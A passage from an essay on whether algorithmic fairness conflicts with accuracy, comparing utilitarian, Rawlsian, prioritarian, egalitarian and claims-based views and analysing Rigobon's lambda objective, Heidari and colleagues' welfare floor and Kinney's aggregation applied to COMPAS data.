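| 30 | 0 | 20 |

Parity makes fewer errors than following the records only if more than 40 people in B are qualified. At exactly 40, parity corrects the bias in the records but overshoots by the same amount. If the true number is below 50, a designer with correct labels could make fewer errors than parity allows.

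Cofone's argument therefore refutes the claim that fairness always reduces accuracy, but it can't establish that there is no trade-off in a given case. That requires evidence about the size of the bias, which is often hard to get. Obermeyer and colleagues could compare costs with medical records, although the number of chronic conditions is itself only a proxy for how much a patient would benefit from the programme. Courts have no comparable record of crimes that police never discovered. Cofone cites estimates that police are more than twice as likely to arrest Black suspects as white suspects, and others of a 9% to 22% gap in the probability of arrest. A designer who used the first figure to correct arrest records would lower the predicted risk of Black defendants far more than one who used the second, and the arrest records alone don't show which correction is right.

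## Whether equal weight is enough for fairness

Even if every label were right and the loss measured exactly how much harm each person suffers, Rigobon's argument would still need the premise that fairness requires only giving each person equal weight. Many philosophers reject this premise, and most of their objections would apply even under those conditions. Some utilitarian replies rest on facts, such as how much a mistake harms a poor person. Others defend adding up harms across people, and no evidence about models could settle whether those replies succeed.

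### Trading one person's errors for another's

A person can sensibly accept a loss now for a larger gain later, because the same person gets both. In *A Theory of Justice* (1999, first published 1971), Rawls argues that classical utilitarians extend this reasoning to a whole society. They imagine an impartial spectator who feels everyone's desires as his own and tries to satisfy them as fully as possible. Rawls objects that by fusing many people into one, utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons."

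Suppose a bank's fraud detector wrongly blocks ten payments a year on each of two cards. An update would cut this to four on one card but raise it to fifteen on the other, so the total would fall from 20 to 19. If both cards belong to Ann, and every blocked payment is equally annoying, she should want the update. If the second card belongs to Bob, he gets five more blocked payments a year, and Ann's benefit doesn't compensate him. A designer who gives every mistake equal weight would install the update in both cases.

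A utilitarian can answer that adding up people's losses doesn't require merging the people. Harsanyi's observer knows that Ann and Bob are different people, and chooses a detector without knowing which card will belong to whom. Rawls aims the charge of merging people at the version of utilitarianism built on the spectator, and he grants at that stage of the book that people choosing fair terms for their society might still adopt some form of the utilitarian principle. The disagreement is then about what such people would choose.

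Rawls thinks they would choose two principles. The first gives everyone the same basic liberties. The second allows social and economic inequalities only if they are attached to positions open to all under fair equality of opportunity, and if they work "to the greatest benefit of the least-advantaged members of society" (Rawls, quoted in Buijsman 2023, *Navigating Fairness Measures and Trade-Offs*). This last condition is the difference principle. Liberty takes precedence over opportunity, and opportunity over the difference principle.

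The Rawlsian designer adopts only that last condition. They would refuse the bank's update because the worst-off customer would have fifteen blocked payments instead of ten. But they would accept an update that left Ann with two and Bob with nine, because Bob would be better off than before, even though the gap between them would be wider.

Even this borrowing changes Rawls's principle. Sen (1979) points out in *Equality of What?* that Rawls measures advantage by "social primary goods", not welfare. Rigobon adds that the Rawlsian objective assumes basic liberties and equal opportunity are already secure, and that systemic inequalities suggest they may not be.

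Buijsman applies Rawls more directly, arguing that a designer should identify the most vulnerable group and then prioritise the fairness measure that has the biggest impact on it. He cites research showing that statistical parity, which might seem the obvious choice in lending, can give a disadvantaged group more loans that its members can't afford, and the defaults leave them worse off. Equalising false positive rates, where a false positive is a loan that the borrower fails to repay, would avoid this.

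Harsanyi argued that Rawls's rule leads to absurd decisions, and he also objected to it on moral grounds. He said it would make us discriminate against the legitimate needs of anyone who is fortunate in some way, whether in wealth, health or talent. Suppose a model estimates how much home care people need, and its estimates are off by ten hours for one patient with an unusual condition and by one hour for each of 999 others. A Rawlsian designer would replace it with a model that is off by 9.9 hours for that patient and by nine hours for everyone else.

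Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, argues that the two thought experiments express different moral ideals, so the dispute is not just a technical one about rational choice under uncertainty. Rawls leaves out probabilities to model autonomy, reciprocity and impartiality, while Harsanyi's equal chances express an ideal of impersonality. Harsanyi supports part of this reading in his notes, where he allows that the equal chances can stand for a purely moral principle, that everyone's interests deserve the same weight at the outset.

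Daskal (2015), in *Original Position Models, Trade-offs and Continuity*, traces the disagreement to the continuity axiom. Suppose that being free and rich is better than being free and poor, and that either is better than being in prison. The axiom implies that some risk of prison is small enough to be worth taking for the chance to be rich. A utilitarian court would therefore accept a slightly higher risk of wrongful detention for everyone in return for a large enough gain of another kind. Someone who gives liberty absolute priority would reject that trade, and no fact about courts could prove them wrong.

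### People who gain less from the same help

Sen objects that a sum of utilities doesn't show how utility is distributed. Utilitarians do care about one kind of equality, which Sen calls equality of marginal utility. They would divide a cake so that an extra crumb would do everyone the same amount of good. This division can still leave people very unequal overall.

His example is a disabled person who gets half as much utility from any given income as a "pleasure-wizard". Suppose the two divide an income of 100, and the pleasure-wizard's utility is the square root of the pleasure-wizard's share.

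| Division | Pleasure-wizard's income | Disabled person's income | Pleasure-wizard's utility | Disabled person's utility | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total | 80 | 20 | 8.94 | 2.24 | 11.18 |
| Equal incomes | 50 | 50 | 7.07 | 3.54 | 10.61 |
| Equal utilities | 20 | 80 | 4.47 | 4.47 | 8.94 |

The utilitarian picks the first row. The disabled person benefits less from each unit of income and, for that reason, also gets less income.

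Sen limits the problem to people who are worse off overall and would also gain less from the next unit of income. If someone worse off would gain more from it, a utilitarian would give them more. Sen also does not assume that the worse off must always take priority, since giving any weight to how well off people are overall, as well as to what they would gain, already departs from utilitarianism.

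A designer can face the same choice when dividing accuracy between groups. Suppose a health service can afford tests to improve its predictions for only one of two groups of patients. Patients in one group have a second illness that halves what they gain from a correct diagnosis. If everything else is equal, a utilitarian would buy tests for the healthier group. Putting more weight on errors about people with more at stake therefore sometimes helps the people who are already best off.

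Utilitarians usually reply that marginal utility diminishes, meaning that extra resources do less good the more a person already has. Suppose a model wrongly denies two people a benefit of 100 a month, and utility is the natural logarithm of income. The mistake lowers utility by 0.223 for someone whose income falls from 500 to 400, but by only 0.025 for someone whose income falls from 4,100 to 4,000. A designer who gives everyone's utility equal weight would therefore accept nine mistakes about the richer person to avoid one about the poorer. Card and Smith similarly treat diminishing returns as a reason to direct efforts to the people who are worst off.

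How well this reply works depends on the facts. If a fixed amount of income is shared among people who all get the same utility from the same income, maximising total utility produces perfect equality. Sen calls this "egalitarianism by serendipity", because equality is not a goal of the theory. But people differ in what they get from the same resources, and in the case of the disabled person the reply fails completely, even though each extra unit of income does less good than the one before.

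A utilitarian could avoid Sen's result by scaling utility so that the disabled person's gains count for more. Sen says this approach meets little resistance "mainly because it says so little". The same objection applies to the loss function in Rigobon's argument. If the designer may enlarge the loss of anyone who seems to deserve more, almost any efficient set of decisions will minimise some version of the total loss, and the premise "count everyone equally" rules out almost nothing. The premise has content only if we could measure people's losses before deciding what is fair.

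### Priority for the worse-off

The philosopher Thomas Nagel imagined a parent of two children, one healthy and one with a painful handicap. The family could move to a suburb where the healthy child would flourish or to a city where the other child could get treatment. The healthy child would gain more from the suburb than the other would from the city, yet Nagel thought it more urgent to help the child who was worse off. In *Equality or Priority?*, Parfit (1995) asks why. One answer is that helping that child would make the two more equal. Another is the Priority View: "Benefiting people matters more the worse off these people are."

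Parfit gives figures for a choice of this kind, and they could also describe two models. The first leaves Ann at 20 on a scale of welfare and Bob at 10. The second, which we can suppose is more accurate, leaves Ann at 25 and Bob at 9. An equal-weight utilitarian prefers the more accurate model because its total is 34 rather than 30. Rawlsian and egalitarian designers prefer the first. A prioritarian, who holds the Priority View, weighs Ann's gain of 5 against Bob's loss of 1 and rejects the more accurate model only if a unit of welfare matters more than five times as much when it goes to Bob. The Priority View doesn't specify how much priority the worse-off should get, which Parfit leaves to judgement.

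The Priority View resembles diminishing marginal utility, but it applies to welfare itself. The figures for Ann and Bob already measure how well off they are, so one more unit is by definition the same benefit to either. Parfit argues that diminishing marginal utility is an empirical generalisation with exceptions, whereas the diminishing moral importance of benefits is a moral claim that always holds. The Priority View therefore still works in Sen's case, where a prioritarian who valued each person's utility by its logarithm would give the disabled person and the pleasure-wizard 50 each.

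Parfit's Levelling Down Objection is that people who think inequality is bad in itself must accept that blinding everyone who can see would be in one way an improvement, even though it would help no blind person. Egalitarians can reply that equality is only one of their values and that the blinding would be terrible overall. But they still have to find something good in it, and many people can't. Egalitarians must also find something good in a parity constraint that adds mistakes about one group without removing any about the other, whereas prioritarians see nothing good in it.

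This objection does not apply to every egalitarian. Some think inequality is unjust only because of how people produced or maintained it, so they would not call an inequality that nobody could have avoided unjust. In Hedden's example of coins in two rooms, the algorithm makes more mistakes in one room because the coins there are harder to predict. Someone who thinks inequality is bad in itself would regret that gap if errors affect how well people fare, but someone concerned with injustice would object only if the designer could have done better for the people in that room and neglected to. The designer would then owe them better predictions, and could not meet that obligation by making worse predictions about everyone else.

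Prediction also raises a question about when to measure how badly off someone is. If two equally well-off people each face a 10% risk of a harmful mistake, their prospects are equal, but one may end up much worse off. Parfit (2012), in *Another defence of the priority view*, compares the importance of the benefits people can expect with that of the benefits they actually get, and asks whether people should sometimes receive chances of a benefit.

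### Equal chances and equal claims

The economist Peter Diamond built an objection to Harsanyi on this question in 1967. Suppose Ann and Bob would benefit equally from a loan, and there is only one. The lender can give it to Ann or toss a coin. If it is equally good for either of them to have the loan, expected utility theory makes the value of the coin toss

½V(Ann only) + ½V(Bob only) = V(Ann only).

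The toss is therefore no better than choosing Ann. Diamond thought it was better because it gives Bob a fair chance. Piller, in *Treating Broome Fairly*, explains that Diamond's objection targets Harsanyi's assumption that social choices should satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory. *Fairness, Risk Preferences and Independence* shows that even very weak concerns for equal chances are inconsistent with the independence axiom.

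Harsanyi replied that the axioms of rational choice apply to social decisions just as they do to private ones. Utilitarians can still favour lotteries for their effects, such as stopping officials from helping their friends. Card and Smith add that a lottery can prevent applicants from gaming the system. They also say that a lender who approves some people at random learns who would repay, though loans that people can't afford could do them serious harm. These effects depend on the circumstances, and in Diamond's example we can suppose that none of them occurs. Tossing a coin still seems fairer. Broome (1984) concludes in *Selecting people randomly* that a utilitarian account of random selection is inadequate.

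The utilitarian sometimes has a better answer. Suppose ten lenders use the same model, each has one loan left, and Ann and Bob have the same score. If the model breaks ties by application number, Ann might get ten offers and Bob none. If each lender tossed its own coin, Bob's chance of ten refusals would be 1 in 1,024. A utilitarian can object to the fixed rule without mentioning fairness, because a tenth offer would benefit Ann far less than a first offer would benefit Bob. This argument doesn't apply when there is only one lender with one loan.

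One can also keep the axioms and describe the outcomes in more detail, so that "Bob loses a fair toss" is a better outcome than "the lender passes over Bob". But the loss function would then have to depend on how the lender reached its decision, and prediction error doesn't.

John Broome explains the appeal of lotteries with a theory of fairness, which Piller sets out. Some reasons for giving a person a good are duties owed to that person, which Broome calls claims. Fairness requires satisfying claims in proportion to their strength, so equal claims call for equal treatment. Since this concerns only how people fare relative to one another, a lender who refuses both Ann and Bob treats them with perfect fairness. Refusing them both is wrong because claims also ought to be satisfied, which is a separate requirement. A lottery is second best in fairness because only one of them gets the loan,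 though both had an equal chance.

When claims differ in strength, Broome's theory supports a weighted lottery. Suppose two patients need the same hospital bed, which would give the first a benefit of 0.70 and the second 0.35, and their claims are proportional to these benefits. A utilitarian gives the bed to the first patient. A weighted lottery gives the first patient a two-thirds chance and the second a one-third chance, which lowers the expected benefit from 0.70 to about 0.58. Critics object that the weights are almost impossible to calculate in practice. The strength of a claim can also depend on how we describe it. Piller observes that if patients have a claim to a reasonably long life, the young have a stronger claim than the old, but if they have a claim to medical attention, age makes no difference.

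Broome treats fairness as one good among others, which can outweigh it. In *Kamm on fairness*, Broome (1998) argues that tossing a coin is the fair way to choose between saving one person and saving five, but that you should save the five without tossing one. In *Fairness versus doing the most good*, Broome (1994) examines the same conflict in medical rationing, using Oregon's plan and its treatment of disabilities as an example. Someone who accepts this theory could agree with Rigobon's utilitarian that we should use the most accurate model, and still call that model unfair.

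Claims also help in judging parity constraints. Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy (2022), in *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart’s Law?*, argue that statistical parity treats groups as equally deserving of the favourable decision, on average, whatever their members' true labels, while equalized odds treats them as equally deserving among people with the same label. Which assumption is right depends on how the decision affects people. In one of their examples, a preventive treatment has severe side effects. Patients who will never get the disease have no claim to the treatment, so equal treatment rates would make little sense if the disease were more common in one group.

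Their hiring example is harder. Every candidate would benefit from an interview, but there are too few interviews for everyone. Weerts and colleagues build on a framework that distinguishes between a person's innate potential, the abilities they have developed, and what is recorded about them. If one group had fewer chances to develop its potential, its members might have claims that even a perfect measure of their present abilities would miss.

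A metric that matches people's claims can stop matching them once a designer optimises for it. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Suppose a lender approves 80% of creditworthy men and 60% of creditworthy women. It could equalise the rates by rejecting a quarter of the creditworthy men it now approves. In Broome's terms the result might be fairer, but it would satisfy no additional claim. Weerts and colleagues conclude that enforcing a fairness metric often fails to produce the fair distribution that motivated it, and can harm the people it was meant to protect.

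### Discrimination that raises the total

The objections so far concern how much people get. Another is that discrimination wrongs a person regardless of its effect on total satisfaction. Rawls notes that if people take pleasure in discriminating against one another, a utilitarian has to count that pleasure along with every other satisfaction. In Rawls's own theory, that pleasure counts for nothing because people have agreed in advance to a principle of equal liberty and have no claim to enjoy its violation.

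Suppose a delivery firm trains a hiring model to predict customer satisfaction. If the firm rejected a minority applicant, a thousand prejudiced customers would each gain 0.01 units of welfare and the applicant would lose 8. Rejection would therefore raise total welfare by 2 units, even though the label is accurate, the loss function tracks welfare, and everyone's welfare has equal weight.

Utilitarians, as Rawls describes them, answer that precepts of justice are secondary rules that society does well to follow almost without exception, because breaking them is nearly always harmful in the end. Prejudice spreads if firms indulge it, and other members of the minority suffer too. Once we count those effects, rejecting the applicant probably lowers the total. Rawls replies that this makes our convictions about justice "a socially useful illusion". The utilitarian verdict also depends on how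 many customers are prejudiced. If we ignore the wider effects, the firm should hire the applicant when 700 customers are prejudiced and reject the applicant when 1,000 are. To someone who thinks the rejection wrongs the applicant, that number is irrelevant.

This kind of objection can conflict with accuracy even when nobody is prejudiced. Weerts and colleagues describe formal equality of opportunity, which forbids direct discrimination by race or gender but permits any relevant criterion, however closely it correlates with either. If gender carries information that the other features lack, a model that leaves it out will be less accurate. Card and Smith classify such rules as restrictions on which policies are acceptable, whatever their results. That puts the rules closer to deontology, the family of theories that hold some acts to be wrong regardless of their consequences.

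Buijsman describes a method by Loi and Christen for combining all of these concerns. It scores algorithms on six moral principles. The first three are a utilitarian, a prioritarian and an egalitarian principle. The other three concern discrimination based on traits people didn't choose, on features that depend on other people's choices, and on statistical facts that result from injustice. The user then weights each principle by the probability that it is true.

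Buijsman objects that nobody knows how to set these weights, and the choice can decide the result. Suppose an accurate model that uses gender scores 0 on utility and −100 on discrimination, while a less accurate one scores −50 and 0. If the user is 60% confident in utilitarianism and 40% in the principle against discrimination, the less accurate model has the better weighted score, −30 compared with −40. At 70% and 30%, the accurate model has the better score, −30 compared with −35.

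### Fairness as a long-run investment

Utilitarianism is one form of consequentialism, the view that only outcomes matter morally. Card and Smith point out that parity constraints can look consequentialist, since designers check them against results. But the constraints consider only the people the model decides about, only the immediate effects, and only one statistic. A consequentialist would also ask what a lending rule does to borrowers' families and neighbourhoods, and what happens over the following years. If vₜ is the good or harm that a policy does in year t, one simple way to add it up is

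value = v₀ + γv₁ + γ²v₂ + …

where γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the future counts.

Suppose that statistical parity in lending would reduce welfare by 10 units this year and then raise it by 4 units a year for five years, as families build up savings and businesses. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the policy's net value is about 4.7, and with γ = 0.5 it is about −6.1. The size of the later benefits is a factual question. They could be negative if the new borrowers default, and Card and Smith cite the subprime mortgage crisis as a warning. How much the future should count is a question of value, so two utilitarians could agree on every prediction and still disagree about whether to require parity. Card and Smith would set a high standard for policies that impose a definite burden now for a possible gain later, because distant effects are hard to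 foresee.

Consequentialism can easily accommodate only this much of fairness. It can recommend parity, lotteries or a ban on using race wherever they do enough good, and it can count the distress that inequality causes. Parfit would say that it then values equality only as a means. This does not yet answer someone who believes that Bob has a complaint about the fraud detector even if its overall effects are for the best.

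The table below assumes correct labels. For the Rawlsian designer it considers only the difference principle.

| Ethical view | What it optimises | Can it favour the most accurate model? | When it sees a conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight utilitarian | The lowest total harm | Yes, if every mistake does the same harm | Some mistakes do more harm than others, or the model has bad long-run effects |
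| Rawlsian | The position of the worst-off | Yes, if no other model would leave the worst-off better off | A less accurate model would do more for the worst-off |
| Prioritarian | Total welfare, with extra weight on benefits to the worse-off | Yes, if its benefits are large enough or go to the worse-off | Its extra benefits go to the better-off and cost the worse-off too much |
| Egalitarian who thinks inequality bad in itself | High welfare and small gaps | Yes, if it leaves small gaps or raises welfare enough to justify larger ones | Another model would narrow the gap, even by levelling down |
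| Egalitarian who objects to unjust treatment | Nothing; it requires people to have their fair share | Yes, if nobody could have avoided the gaps it leaves | The gaps come from neglect or unequal treatment |
| Broome | Fairness to people's claims, weighed against the total good | Yes, even when it is unfair, if it does enough good | People with equal claims get different results or different chances |
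| Diamond | Welfare, together with fair chances | Yes, if it settles ties by lottery | A fixed rule gives no chance to someone with an equally good case |
| Opponent of discrimination as a wrong in itself | Nothing; it limits the grounds for a decision | Yes, if the model uses no forbidden ground | A forbidden trait would improve the predictions |

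## Objectives between the total and the worst-off

Rigobon constructs a family of objectives between the utilitarian and Rawlsian designs, with one adjustable setting, λ (lambda). The designer comes close to minimising the total loss when λ is small and the worst-off person's loss when it is large.

### How the λ family works

If a model's losses on n people are ℓ₁ to ℓₙ, the designer minimises

L(λ) = (1/λ) × ln[(exp(λℓ₁) + exp(λℓ₂) + … + exp(λℓₙ))/n],

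where exp(x) is the number e raised to the power x, ln is the natural logarithm, and λ is any positive number. The exponential makes large losses count for more than their size. Taking the logarithm and dividing by λ puts the result back into the units of the original loss.

When λ is close to zero, exp(λℓ) is roughly 1 + λℓ. The average in square brackets is then about 1 + λ × average loss, and its logarithm is about λ × average loss. Dividing by λ leaves the average loss, which the utilitarian minimises.

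When λ is large, the largest exponential dwarfs the others. The average in brackets can't exceed the largest term, and it is at least 1/n of that term, so

largest loss − (ln n)/λ ≤ L(λ) ≤ largest loss.

As λ grows, the margin (ln n)/λ shrinks to zero and L approaches the largest individual loss, which the Rawlsian minimises. In a population of a million, ln n is about 13.8, so λ = 138 guarantees that L is within about 0.1 of the largest loss.

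Rigobon proves that, under three conditions, the model with the lowest L approaches the utilitarian's choice, a model with the lowest possible average loss, as λ goes to zero. Under the same conditions, it approaches the Rawlsian's choice, a model with the lowest possible maximum loss, as λ grows. The possible labels must form a compact set (one that is closed and bounded), the predictions that the available models could make for each person must also form a compact set, and the loss function must be continuous. If several models tie for the lowest maximum loss, the theorem does not establish which of them the designer ends up with. Rigobon conjectures that it is the one with the lowest second-largest loss, with any further ties broken by the third-largest loss, and so on.

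Suppose one model gives three people losses of [1, 2, 3] and another gives them [0.5, 2.75, 2.75]. Both average 2, so a utilitarian is indifferent. A Rawlsian prefers the second model because its largest loss is smaller.

| λ | L for [1, 2, 3] | L for [0.5, 2.75, 2.75] |
|---|---|---|
| Limit as λ goes to 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 2.03 | 2.05 |
| 1 | 2.31 | 2.40 |
| 2.41 | 2.58 | 2.58 |
| 5 | 2.78 | 2.67 |
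| 20 | 2.95 | 2.73 |
| Limit as λ grows | 3 | 2.75 |

Lower is better, so [1, 2, 3] wins when λ is below about 2.41 and [0.5, 2.75, 2.75] wins above it. (A footnote in Rigobon's paper uses the same numbers but gives the directions the wrong way round.) The reason is that, for small λ,

L(λ) ≈ average loss + (λ/2) × variance of the losses,

and the variance is 0.67 for [1, 2, 3] but 1.125 for [0.5, 2.75, 2.75]. A designer with a small λ therefore cares about how spread out the losses are, and not specifically about the worst-off person. Someone who simply added a penalty for the largest loss to the average would always choose [0.5, 2.75, 2.75].

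If every mistake has a loss of 1 and every correct prediction a loss of 0, λ does not affect which model is chosen. With an error rate of r, the average in brackets is 1 + r × (exp(λ) − 1), which is lowest for the most accurate model. λ matters only when losses vary in size, as with hours of home care, or when the designer treats a group's error rate as the loss of each of its members. In the earlier example of 900 red and 100 blue people, Model 1 had error rates of 10% and 30%, and Model 2 had 13% for both. Using those rates as fractions, the designer switches from Model 1 to the less accurate Model 2 when λ exceeds about 4.4. Rigobon's own group version averages over groups instead of people, so even at small λ it gives each group equal weight and is not utilitarian.

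### Outliers and mistaken records

*On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning* (Li, Beirami and colleagues, 2021) studies the same formula and shows that each person's influence on the model during training is proportional to exp(λ × their loss). With λ = 1, someone with a loss of 3 has about 7.4 times the influence of someone with a loss of 1. With λ = 5, the ratio is about 22,000. A large enough benefit to others can still justify harming the worst-off, but the benefit required rises very quickly as λ increases.

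This is dangerous when labels are wrong. A very large loss might come from a person the model serves badly or from a typing error in the records. Li and colleagues also allow negative values of λ, which reduce the influence of outliers and suit data with many errors. *Benefits of Online Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization* (2025) applies the idea to models that learn from one record at a time, and describes the setting as a continuous spectrum of trade-offs between fairness and robustness. So a designer who can't tell a neglected person from a bad record doesn't know whether λ should be positive or negative, and better records will help with that where better ethical theory won't.

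### Risk aversion behind the veil

Harsanyi's impartial observer has an equal chance of being anyone. Rigobon shows that minimising L gives the same choice such an observer would make if their utility from a loss of ℓ were −exp(λℓ). An observer with this utility dislikes risk, and λ measures how strongly.

L is the guaranteed loss that the observer would find as bad as the gamble. An equal chance of losing 1, 2 or 3 has an average loss of 2, but an observer with λ = 1 would accept a guaranteed loss of up to 2.31 to avoid the gamble, and one with λ = 5 would accept up to 2.78. The Rawlsian designer corresponds to an observer with unlimited risk aversion.

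Adding the same amount to everyone's loss doesn't change this observer's choices, but multiplying everyone's loss by the same factor does. If λ is 1 when the designer measures errors in hours, it has to be 1/60 when they measure the same errors in minutes to keep the choices the same. We therefore can't tell how cautious the designer is from λ without knowing the unit.

Rigobon suggests that designers could base λ on the risk appetite of the people affected, with low values for minor decisions and high ones for credit and criminal justice. But people's attitudes to risk differ, so a single λ can match only some of them. The observer also knows more than people do in Rawls's thought experiment because, as Rigobon acknowledges, merely being in the dataset may reveal that someone is applying for a high-interest loan or has been in prison.

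### A new ethics or a new utility function?

In the earlier home-care example, Model A's errors were zero and three hours, and Model B's were two hours each, so A is more accurate when measured in hours. A designer who minimises L prefers B when

exp(2λ) < (1 + exp(3λ))/2,

which is true whenever λ is above about 0.48. This designer chooses the less accurate model, but it isn't clear that they have given up utilitarianism. Rigobon describes L as "effectively utilitarian", because it ranks models by total utility and gives everyone the same weight. Only the utility function has changed, since it is no longer a linear function of loss.

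Two designers could both use λ = 1, and so choose the same model every time, for different reasons. One is a utilitarian who thinks harm grows exponentially with the size of the error, so that a three-hour error does about 11 times as much harm as a one-hour error. The other is a prioritarian who thinks the three-hour error does three times as much harm but gives more weight to the worse-off.

Utilitarians and prioritarians disagree about something real only if we can measure well-being independently of how people should choose under risk. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk explain that Harsanyi's theorem links the two. If one more unit of well-being adds the same utility however much a person already has, then people should be neutral about risks to their well-being, and the theorem supports utilitarianism. If each unit adds less utility than the one before, people should avoid such risks, and the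 theorem supports prioritarianism. We could tell which is right if we had a separate scale of well-being, and there are several candidates. One is based on how many years in a poor state are as good as one year in a good state, but this assumes that well-being adds up over time.

Greaves doubts that a separate scale exists. On this view, words such as "well-being" did not refer to a precise quantity before decision theory defined one. Sen's complaint that Harsanyi's utilities might not measure well-being is therefore "a semantic storm in a teacup". Sen thinks we can judge the size of gains in well-being by introspection. If Greaves is right, the two designers may differ only in how they describe their choice, but if Sen is right, at least one of them is mistaken about how much harm an error does or how much it matters.

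This blurs Rigobon's dilemma, in which anyone who asserts a tradeoff must deny either that utility is tied to accuracy or that equal weighting is fair. A designer who prefers Model B could deny either claim, and their choices would not show which one they rejected.

The blurring has limits, though. L can never rise when one person's loss falls and nobody else's changes, so a designer who minimises L has no reason to level down. L also ignores how the model reached its predictions. Someone who wants equal error rates for their own sake, or who objects to using race, can't express that by choosing λ and has to say that equal weighting is not enough for fairness.

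Within the family, there is still a conflict between the total and the worst-off, and both sides have a claim to be fair. Rigobon therefore calls it a tradeoff between "Utilitarian good" and "Rawlsian good", and compares the designer to someone choosing how much of one good to give up for more of another. How much the designer must give up depends on the data. In one of Rigobon's datasets, changing λ makes almost no difference.

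### A minimum level of welfare

Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance*, use a similar observer but keep accuracy as the objective. Their designer minimises prediction loss subject to a floor, τ, on average utility:

(b₁^α + b₂^α + … + bₙ^α)/n ≥ τ.

Here b is a person's benefit, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how risk-averse the observer is, with a smaller α meaning more aversion. When the model predicts an amount, such as a salary, the benefit is the prediction minus what the person deserves, plus 1, so people gain when the model predicts more than they deserve.

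One of their examples compares a model that gives five people a benefit of 0.8 each with one that gives them 0.78, 0.9, 0.92, 1.1 and 1.3. A designer who cared only about equality would choose the equal benefits, although four of the five people would be clearly better off under the other model and the fifth would lose only 0.02. With α = 0.5, average utility is 0.894 for the equal benefits and 0.996 for the unequal ones, so the unequal benefits score higher on the welfare measure.

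Multiplying all benefits by the same number doesn't change the ranking that Heidari and colleagues use, but adding the same amount to all of them can. The reverse is true for Rigobon's family of objectives. Choosing between the two means deciding whether equal differences or equal ratios in benefits matter, a question left open in both papers.

Because people benefit from errors in their favour, this floor can reduce accuracy even when perfect prediction is possible. Heidari and colleagues prove that if a linear model could predict every label perfectly and τ is above 1, the best solution is to raise everyone's prediction by

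τ^(1/α) − 1.

With τ = 1.1, this is 0.21 when α is 0.5 and 0.13 when α is 0.8. Accuracy also fell in their experiments as they raised τ or lowered α. Not all of this loss comes from avoiding risk. In the linear case, everyone gets the same benefit, so there is no risk to avoid, and a smaller α increases the loss only because the same τ then requires a larger benefit.

The conflict here comes from the definition of a good outcome. In Heidari and colleagues' analysis of the COMPAS data, a defendant's benefit is 1 for a correct prediction, 0 if the model wrongly predicts that they will reoffend, and 1.5 if it wrongly predicts that they won't. Average utility is therefore highest if the model predicts that nobody will reoffend. Heidari and colleagues intend the measure to cover only the people the model makes predictions about, so it leaves out anyone a released defendant might harm.

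### Combining fairness and accuracy as separate values

Kinney takes a different approach, treating fairness and accuracy as separate values and asking how someone who cares about both should combine them. The argument applies Harsanyi's aggregation theorem to measures instead of people. It is as if each measure had its own adviser who cared about nothing else. The premises are:

1. For each measure of accuracy or fairness, the designer has a utility function that rises with the score, and ranks risky prospects on that measure by expected utility.
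2. The designer also ranks risky prospects overall by the expected value of a single function.
3. If two prospects have the same expected utility on every measure, they are equally good overall.

It follows that

overall value = constant + w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + …,

where each u is the utility of one measure's score and each w is a fixed weight. The formula is linear in the utilities, not in the scores. A designer can value each further point of accuracy less than the last, so a point of accuracy need not always be worth the same amount of fairness.

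The argument depends most on the third premise. Suppose one coin toss will produce either a model that is both accurate and fair or a model that is neither. A second will produce either an accurate but unfair model or a fair but inaccurate one. If a good score has a utility of 1 and a bad score 0, each measure has an expected utility of 0.5 in both tosses, so the premise implies that the tosses are equally good. But someone who thinks a model is worth using only if it is both accurate and fair would prefer the first toss.

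Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve reject the corresponding premise about people because it ignores the risk that one person will end up very badly off. Kinney grants that this objection has force when the utilities represent real people's well-being, but replies that these advisers are imaginary, so nobody is wronged when one of them does badly. This reply is only partly convincing, since a bad fairness score often means that a model's decisions are unfair to real people. It also doesn't address the designer who wants both accuracy and fairness.

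Kinney would allow that designer an extra utility function that depends on both scores, such as their product. The theorem would still hold, but it would rule out very little, because a designer could add any overall value function to the list as one more utility function and give it all the weight.

The premises also don't determine the weights, which Kinney thinks people should settle through moral and political debate. They don't require the weights to be positive, so a designer who preferred unfair models could accept all three premises. To exclude this, Kinney would need the stronger premise that improving one score without lowering any other makes a model better overall. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out that Harsanyi's 1955 version of the theorem, which also concerned only prospects that are equally good for everyone, doesn't require positive weights either.

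Whether fairness should have its own term depends on why it matters. If unequal errors are bad only because they harm people, a welfare measure already includes that harm, and a separate fairness term would count it twice. If fairness is a good in its own right, as Broome holds, Kinney's formula can include it, but Rigobon's can't.

### The COMPAS illustration

Kinney applies the formula to 7,212 COMPAS predictions from Broward County, treating each score as a probability, so that a 7 means a 70% chance of reoffending. The two accuracy measures are the Brier score and the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability the model gave to what happened. The fairness measure compares the average predicted risk among Black defendants who did not reoffend, which was nearly 44%, with the average among all other defendants who did not reoffend, which was 29%. All three scores are negative,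 and closer to zero is better.

| Measure | Score | Utility, as 1 divided by the score's size | Utility with a logarithm for fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | −0.459 | 2.18 | 2.18 |
| Logarithmic score | −0.740 | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| Fairness gap | −0.145 | 6.90 | 1.93 |

With positive weights that add up to 1, COMPAS has its highest value under the first set of utilities when all the weight is on fairness. Kinney finds this strange because the tool is notorious for unfairness. One response is to accept that COMPAS is even more inaccurate than it is unfair. The other is to change the fairness utility to the natural logarithm of 6.90, which is 1.93. COMPAS then has its highest value when all the weight is on the Brier score.

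We can't tell from either result whether COMPAS is more unfair or more inaccurate, because the units are arbitrary. If we wrote the fairness gap as 14.5 percentage points instead of 0.145, its utility under the first method would fall from 6.90 to 0.07. Kinney recognises that the overall value of a single model means little and that the formula is mainly useful for comparing models. In those comparisons, the shape of the utility function matters as much as the weights. Suppose we ignored the logarithmic score and compared COMPAS with a model that had a Brier score of −0.48 and a fairness gap of 0.10. The other model would beat COMPAS if fairness had more than about 3% of the weight under the first method, or more than about 20% under the logarithmic method.

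The accuracy figures also depend on how Kinney converts COMPAS scores into probabilities. The scores only rank defendants, and only about 60% of those who scored 7 reoffended. A model that gave everyone a 50% chance would have a logarithmic score of −0.693, better than the −0.740 for COMPAS, and no fairness gap. Dividing 1 by the gap would give that useless model an infinite utility for fairness, so it would beat every model with a gap, however small the weight on fairness.

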